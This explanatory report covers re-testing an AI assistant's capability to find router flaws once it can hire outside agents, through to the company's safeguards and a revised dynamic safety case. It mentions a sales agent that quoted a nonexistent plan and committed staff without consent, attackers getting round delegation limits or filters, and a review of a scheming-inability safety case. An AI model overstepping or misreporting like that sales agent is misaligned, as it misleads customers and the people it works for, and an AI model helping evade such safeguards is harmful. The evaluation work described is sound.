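Suppose the security firm lists its conversion agent on 10 April with an accurate description. The watch collects the listing within two days, the agent passes the probe, and the targeted test starts before the end of the month. That test puts the best achievable result well above 27%, so a full test follows immediately. The company would have had until mid-July to test again if it had relied on the date trigger alone.

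If the firm describes its product vaguely, the watch may miss it. The assistant might still find the agent on half its jobs, and its score in the May run would then be about 40%, which would set off the measured trigger. The same monthly run would detect an unannounced upgrade if the upgrade changed the score enough.

The worst case is an agent that an attacker knows about but neither the watch nor the assistant finds. The monthly score then stays near 14.8%, no unfamiliar name appears in the logs, and only the July test could reveal the gain. Even that test will miss it if the evaluators let the assistant choose its own agents and don't look for better ones themselves.

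## Running the repeat test and acting on the result

In the simplest repeat test, evaluators would give the assistant January's tasks with April's registry and compare the score with January's 14.8%. If the score were higher, the cause could be the conversion agent, a more lenient grader, or a change by the company that hosts the model. To tell these apart, evaluators also have to rerun the January conditions.

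### Comparing the old and new conditions

The evaluators run the assistant under the January environment snapshot and under the current one, both with and without outside agents. They use the same weights and tasks throughout and complete all the runs within a few days.

| Comparison | What can explain a difference, apart from chance |
|---|---|
| January's conditions without outside agents: today's run and January's record | A changed grader, changed hosting, or an unrecorded change to the model or harness |
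| Both snapshots without outside agents, run today | Changes to the assistant's own tools, permissions or harness |
| One snapshot with and without outside agents, run today | What the agents in that snapshot add |
| Both snapshots with outside agents, run today | New, upgraded, cheaper or missing agents, plus any changes to the assistant's own set-up |

If the assistant's own set-up hasn't changed since January, a single run without outside agents serves for both snapshots. If it has changed, the growth in what outside agents add is

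(*N*₁ − *N*₀) − (*O*₁ − *O*₀),

where *N* is the success rate under the new snapshot, *O* is the rate under the old one, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without outside agents. Evaluators can isolate one agent's effect by removing it from the current set and running the tasks again.

Rerunning the old condition ensures that the same grader scores both conditions, so a change of grader doesn't distort the comparison. Suppose the company has replaced the language model that checks reports of flaws, and the new model adds 3 points to every score. Comparing today's scores for the new agents with January's record would overstate the agents' effect by 3 points, much as a new reviewer distorted the scores of the interviewing agent Zara. If both conditions are run today, the 3 points cancel out.

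The grader's errors cancel only if it is equally lenient in both conditions. It might, for example, give higher scores to reports that quote tidy source code. The evaluators should therefore hide from the grader which condition each report came from, and have it score January's saved reports again.

Hosted models can also change over time, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents' work, treats rerunning a prompt on one a month later as a new experiment. Results also vary within a single day. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, restarted coding agents from the middle of earlier runs. One small model took different actions in 90–96% of the restarts, even though the model was unchanged and its settings were meant to remove randomness. Evaluators should therefore repeat the old condition several times to see how much the score varies by itself.

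### When an old agent no longer exists

Some of the agents from January may have closed or changed by April. If evaluators saved those agents' replies, they can play them back. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for building and testing company agents, matches recorded replies to the content of each request. This works well for a file identifier, which should give the same answer whenever it receives the same file, but much less well for an agent that holds a conversation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for requests that match no recorded reply.

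Playback becomes misleading once the system acts differently from the recorded run. Gonuguntla tested this by switching models partway through coding tasks. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one about three-quarters of the time. An evaluation based on stored runs predicted failure for all three switches that succeeded and success for two that failed. This was a small pilot in which the models solved at most 3% of tasks before any switch, and it swapped models rather than remote agents. But a new remote agent can also lead a system to act in ways that no recording covers.

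Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a faithful replay. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. They reproduced 42 runs with the stated settings, and 68 when they also reset the random-number generator before every step. Most of that gap came from differences in the printed text. When they compared only the final databases and test verdicts, the counts rose to 66 and 70.

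A substitute agent can respond to new requests, but it may be better or worse than the original. A better substitute raises the score for the old condition and hides part of the gain since January, while a worse one exaggerates the gain. Evaluators can check the substitute against the original's saved output, including its failures. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulated tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 real interactions, half of them failures. Simulations built from documentation alone returned generic errors where the real tools gave specific ones. Substitutes for people can also mislead evaluators. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared language models playing customers with 451 real people and found that the simulated customers inflated agents' success rates.

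Sometimes neither recordings nor substitutes are good enough, and evaluators have to say they can't identify the cause. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for this in its plan for evaluating platforms where people offer their own agents' services. Before the test, evaluators fix which old version, budget, main measures and test tasks they will use. They then run the old and new versions on the same unseen tasks under comparable conditions. If the versions can't be matched, test answers have leaked, or human help can't be separated from the system's own improvement, they report that attribution is not possible. They report "no observed improvement" only after a valid comparison.

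DelegateEval has no dataset or results yet, and its rules concern agents that learn from their work. The rules apply just as well when the supply of agents changes, because the evaluator still needs a matched "before" condition. In the router case, January's agents together added only 0.2 points, so if they were no longer available, a run without outside agents would be a close substitute for the old condition.

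If the assistant's best score today is above the threshold, the company has to act, even if it doesn't know why the score rose. The cause matters when the company chooses what to do, since blocking a new agent won't help if the gain came from somewhere else.

### How many tasks the test needs

The required number of tasks depends mainly on the size of the gain that the evaluators want to detect. Suppose they run different tasks in each condition, with one attempt at each. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. They use a one-sided test because they are asking only whether capability has gone up. The number of tasks per condition is then approximately

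*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new success rates. Detecting a rise from 15% to 25% takes about 195 tasks per condition, and a rise from 15% to 40% takes about 37. A rise from 15% to 20% takes about 710, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

Using the same tasks in both conditions usually reduces the number of tasks needed. Some routers are harder than others whichever agents the assistant can hire, and comparing each router with itself removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this pairing helps whenever two systems tend to find the same questions easy. Suppose a new agent turns 13% of routers from failures into successes and 3% from successes into failures, for a net gain of 10 points. By the same approximation, the evaluators then need about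 93 routers instead of 195. Pairing helps little if success depends mostly on luck within each attempt.

Small tests can easily miss moderate gains, even with pairing. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a paired, two-sided test with 60 tasks would detect a true 5-point improvement only 7.9% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task also help, up to a point. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of a 164-question programming test on which models get about half the questions right. Without pairing or repetition, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

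The router company has 50 routers and makes ten attempts at each, but it can't treat these as 500 independent tasks. If *V* is the variance of the true gain from one router to another, *C* is the variance from chance in a single pair of attempts, and *K* is the number of attempts per router in each condition, the standard error of the average gain is

√[(*V* + *C*/*K*) / 50].

If *V* is 0.04, meaning that the gain typically varies by 20 points between routers, and *C* is 0.255, one attempt per router gives an 80% chance of detecting a 19-point gain. Ten attempts per router give the same chance of detecting a 9-point gain. To detect a gain below 7 points with that reliability, the company would need more routers, however many attempts it made on each. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example in which detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine complete runs per agent, but that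 calculation covers only variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks.

### Searching for the best result and measuring typical use

The evaluators need two scores for the current snapshot. To measure typical use, they run the assistant in the normal harness on requests like those its customers make and let it choose its own agents. To measure the best achievable result, they look for agents themselves, name them in the instructions, combine them, and drop any that do poor work.

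Evaluators should choose a strategy using separate practice routers, then measure it once on the test routers. Suppose they instead try 20 strategies on the same 40 routers, and every strategy has a true success rate of 15%. The highest score will still be about 26% on average, so reporting it would show a gain that doesn't exist. Evaluators should also record how long they searched for a strategy, because a later team that searches for twice as long may get a higher score even if no agent has changed.

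The two scores inform different decisions, so averaging them would be a mistake. The person who compares the assistant with the capability threshold uses the best achievable result. The typical result shows how often ordinary customers will encounter the new ability, perhaps by accident, and whether a safeguard has to work on thousands of jobs a day or only a few.

### Keeping hazardous tasks away from strangers

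Evaluators can't send every task to a live registry. In a test of whether a system can help someone make a biological weapon, a stranger could learn something dangerous from either the request or the answer. The answer would also remain in the remote agent's logs, and perhaps in the logs of other agents it hired, and nobody could get the material back.

Evaluators can send remote agents harmless tasks that need similar skills to the dangerous ones. These could be programs in which the evaluators have planted flaws, which they write themselves, or laboratory problems about a harmless organism. Such tasks are less informative than the originals because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that professional programmers overlooked, and a problem about a harmless organism may not require the specialist knowledge that makes the dangerous version difficult. Remote agents may also accept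 a harmless job and refuse the real one, in which case the substitute overstates the help available.

The error can also go the other way. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that tests with more realistic surroundings consistently find more unsafe behaviour than less realistic tests of similar risks. That result concerns systems' behaviour rather than their capabilities, but it is a reason not to treat a reassuring result on simplified tasks as final.

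Evaluators can measure part of the difference by running both the hazardous tasks and the substitutes in a closed laboratory, with agents they host themselves, and comparing the scores. They then run only the substitutes on the live registry. If the hosted agents raise both scores by similar amounts, a gain from live agents on the substitutes is better evidence of a gain on the hazardous tasks. For an especially important agent, the developer could pay the provider to install a copy in the laboratory.

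### What outside evaluators need

A company that tests its own product has a commercial interest in a low score, which is a good reason to involve outsiders. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its output. They receive basic information, including its instructions, tools and permissions.
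- At the middle level, they can also see some of the model's internal signals and train it on their own data. They learn non-public details of how its tools connect.
- At the highest level, they have full access to the model's internals and learn how the harness works.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that the lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model, and the middle level a release with a significant jump in capability. A new remote agent doesn't fit this scheme well, because it can cause a jump in capability without any update to the model. For a repeat test, access to the model's internals probably matters less than practical access to the deployed system. The evaluators need the exact version that the company tested in January, even if newer ones have replaced it, along with the harness, the snapshot and the saved outputs. They also need a budget and the freedom to hire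 any agent they find. Finally, they need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the EU Code's 20 business days. A repeat test has no release deadline, so the developer has less reason to hurry evaluators. But wider access raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts, audit trails and access through controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers.

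### Limiting delegation, adding safeguards or withdrawing the system

If the best achievable result is above the threshold, the company can restrict the hiring of agents, restrict dangerous uses of the assistant, or withdraw it.

| Response | Who can apply it | Cost to users | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list of remote agents | The deploying company, or a customer's administrators | Useful new agents wait for approval | Upgrades to approved agents; users who hire other agents themselves |
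| Fixed agent versions | The remote agent's provider, usually under a contract | Users miss improvements and repairs | Changes that the provider doesn't disclose |
| Spending limit | The deploying company, the marketplace or the user | Expensive but legitimate jobs fail | Price cuts; users who pay separately |
| Staged access | The deploying company or the model developer | Some users wait or have to prove who they are | Misuse by approved users; stolen accounts |
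| Stronger safeguards, such as filters and refusals | The deploying company or the model developer | The assistant refuses some harmless requests | New ways round the safeguards |
| Withdrawal | Whoever runs the product or hosts the model | Users lose every function | Rival systems; copies of the weights |

Limits on delegation work best when software outside the model enforces them, because clever instructions can't then persuade the model to ignore them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires that a hired agent do only what both the hiring agent and the original user are allowed to do. The control software recalculates these permissions at every step. Limits on time and on the number of successive hires apply to the whole job. A company can enforce these rules among its own agents, but it can't stop an outside agent from hiring someone else without the company's knowledge.

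New limits also have to apply to jobs already under way. The harness should check the approved list again just before it sends the file, in case the company has removed the agent since the assistant chose it. DelegateEval proposes the same check for revoked permissions.

A narrow limit on an agent is often enough after a minor incident. Li and colleagues describe a case at HeyGen, a video company whose AI sales agent quoted $4,800 a year for a plan that didn't exist and promised that colleagues would attend meetings they hadn't agreed to. HeyGen kept the agent in use but restricted its quotes to approved plans and required human approval before it committed anyone's time.

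Spending limits mostly just delay the use of outside agents. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, a conversion agent that charges $1.50 a job today would fit within a $1 limit in about two months.

A greater weakness of every limit on delegation is that users can hire agents themselves. Someone who wants to attack routers can pay the security firm for a conversion and upload the source code to the assistant, which reads it as well as before. Here, the assistant's ability to hire agents is only a convenience for the attacker. A limit would give more protection in a job where two agents exchange hundreds of messages, because relaying them by hand would be much harder. Evaluators can measure this protection by including a condition in which they hire the agent separately and pass its work to the assistant. If the score is barely lower than when the assistant hires the agent,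 the company needs safeguards on the dangerous task itself.

#### After the weights are public

None of these responses restricts someone who runs a downloaded model in a private harness. The developer can only add safeguards to later versions or stop publishing new weights. Companies that host the model for others can still apply approved lists and filters to their own customers.

The people who supply the missing ability still have some control. A registry can remove the conversion agent, and the security firm can check its customers or refuse bulk orders. These measures would also inconvenience legitimate customers, and neither works if the conversion agent's weights are public too. Defenders can also make the ability less useful. Router manufacturers could run the same combination of agents on their own products and fix the flaws before an attacker finds them, although many owners never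 install updates.

### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The router company argued in its January case that the assistant couldn't find flaws often enough to need stronger safeguards. A traditional safety case stays much the same until somebody redesigns the system. In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for advanced AI, building on earlier work in aviation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal links claims in the argument to live measurements, called safety performance indicators, and uses partly automated software to help people revise the case. When an indicator passes a limit set in advance, the company can see which claim has lost its support.

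The router company could link its January argument to these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | The claim loses its support if |
|---|---|---|
| No agent within reach converts router programs well | Best result on the fixed set of router programs | An agent converts 60% or more |
| The assistant stays well below the threshold in typical use | Monthly score with the live registry | The score reaches 24.8% |
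| The company would notice a new agent | Days since it last collected listings | More than three days have passed |

The last row is there because a broken monitor reports nothing, just as a working one does when the registry has no new entries. Missing data should therefore count against the claim.

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing, in which the main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The supporting evidence includes a comparison with the previous version, indicators that stay within agreed limits, and a dated record of who approved the change. For a system that hires agents, the company would have to extend "update" to cover changes made by people outside the company. Lee and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that the supplier of an underlying model may change it without telling the system's owner.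 Their case study, an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern, so it doesn't test this one.

A safety case can easily leave out the information needed to tell when it no longer holds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the model or also its harness, memory and tools. Without that information, nobody can say whether a new tool would undermine the argument. The reviewers recommended that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

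Indicators detect only the failures that somebody thought to measure, so a dynamic safety case still needs full tests at fixed dates. The safety case is most useful for ensuring that the company notices when a known weak point fails and that somebody has to act.

### The router case from trigger to decision

Suppose the security firm lists its conversion agent on Friday 10 April at $1.50 a job, and by 14 April the agent has correctly converted 17 of the 20 probe programs.

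The targeted test begins on 20 April, within the five working days that the trigger rule allows. The assistant attempts each of the 50 January routers twice, once without outside agents and once after the evaluators tell it to use the conversion agent. The evaluators send the firm only software that manufacturers already publish, and they keep any flaws they find inside the company. The assistant succeeds on 7 routers without outside agents and 31 with the conversion agent. It succeeds on 25 routers only with the agent and on one only without it, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The 62% success rate with the agent is far above the 27% that requires a full test. On 24 April the company stops the assistant from hiring unapproved agents for security work, including on jobs already running, while the evaluators continue in a separate test account.

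The full test runs from 27 April to 15 May, with ten attempts per router in each condition. The agents' fees total at most $5,000. One of January's agents, the log summariser, has closed, so the evaluators leave it out and record the omission. They use 15 other routers to choose the best strategy.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| January's record, no outside agents | 14.6% |
| January's record, with January's agents | 14.8% |
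| Today, no outside agents | 17.6% |
| Today, with January's remaining agents | 17.8% |
| Today, with current agents except the conversion agent | 18.0% |
| Today, with current agents and the assistant's own choices | 42.0% |
| Today, with current agents and the evaluators' best strategy | 66.0% |
| Today, with evaluators buying conversions and uploading the source code | 65.4% |

The company has changed its grader since January. The new grader scores January's saved reports from the runs without outside agents at 17.4%, so the change of grader explains nearly all of the 3-point rise in the unaided score. The conversion agent adds 24 points in typical use (42.0 − 18.0), and better choices by the evaluators add another 24 (66.0 − 42.0).

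The most pessimistic assumption about the precision of the 66% result is that each router is either always or never solvable. Under that assumption, the standard error is 6.7 points and the lower 95% limit is about 55%, still above the 50% threshold. An outside evaluator with access to the same version, harness and budget repeats the best strategy on 20 of the routers and gets a similar result.

On 19 May the person responsible for the decision considers relying only on the existing limit on hiring. This isn't enough, because an attacker who buys the conversion separately does almost as well, as the last row of the table shows. Withdrawing the assistant would stop that attacker from using it, but every customer who uses it for other work would lose it too.

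As a safeguard, the company therefore lets the assistant search for flaws in router software only for customers who make the device or have the maker's permission. Those customers may hire the conversion agent again. Independent researchers, who often test products without the maker's permission, have to apply for access and wait up to three working days. Some will be refused, and some routers will stay unsafe for longer as a result.

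Before lifting the temporary limit for approved customers, the evaluators try to bypass the new safeguard 150 times, partly by rewriting converted code to look like ordinary source code. None of the attempts succeeds, so the success rate of such attempts is below about 2% at 95% confidence. A patient attacker may find a method the evaluators didn't try, so they will repeat the test every month with new methods.

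The company also rewrites its safety case. It can no longer argue that the assistant can't find flaws often enough to matter, so the new case depends on preventing unapproved users from using that ability. The main indicator becomes the share of the monthly attempts that get past the safeguard. If any attempt succeeds, the company will suspend flaw-finding in router software for everyone until it repairs the safeguard.
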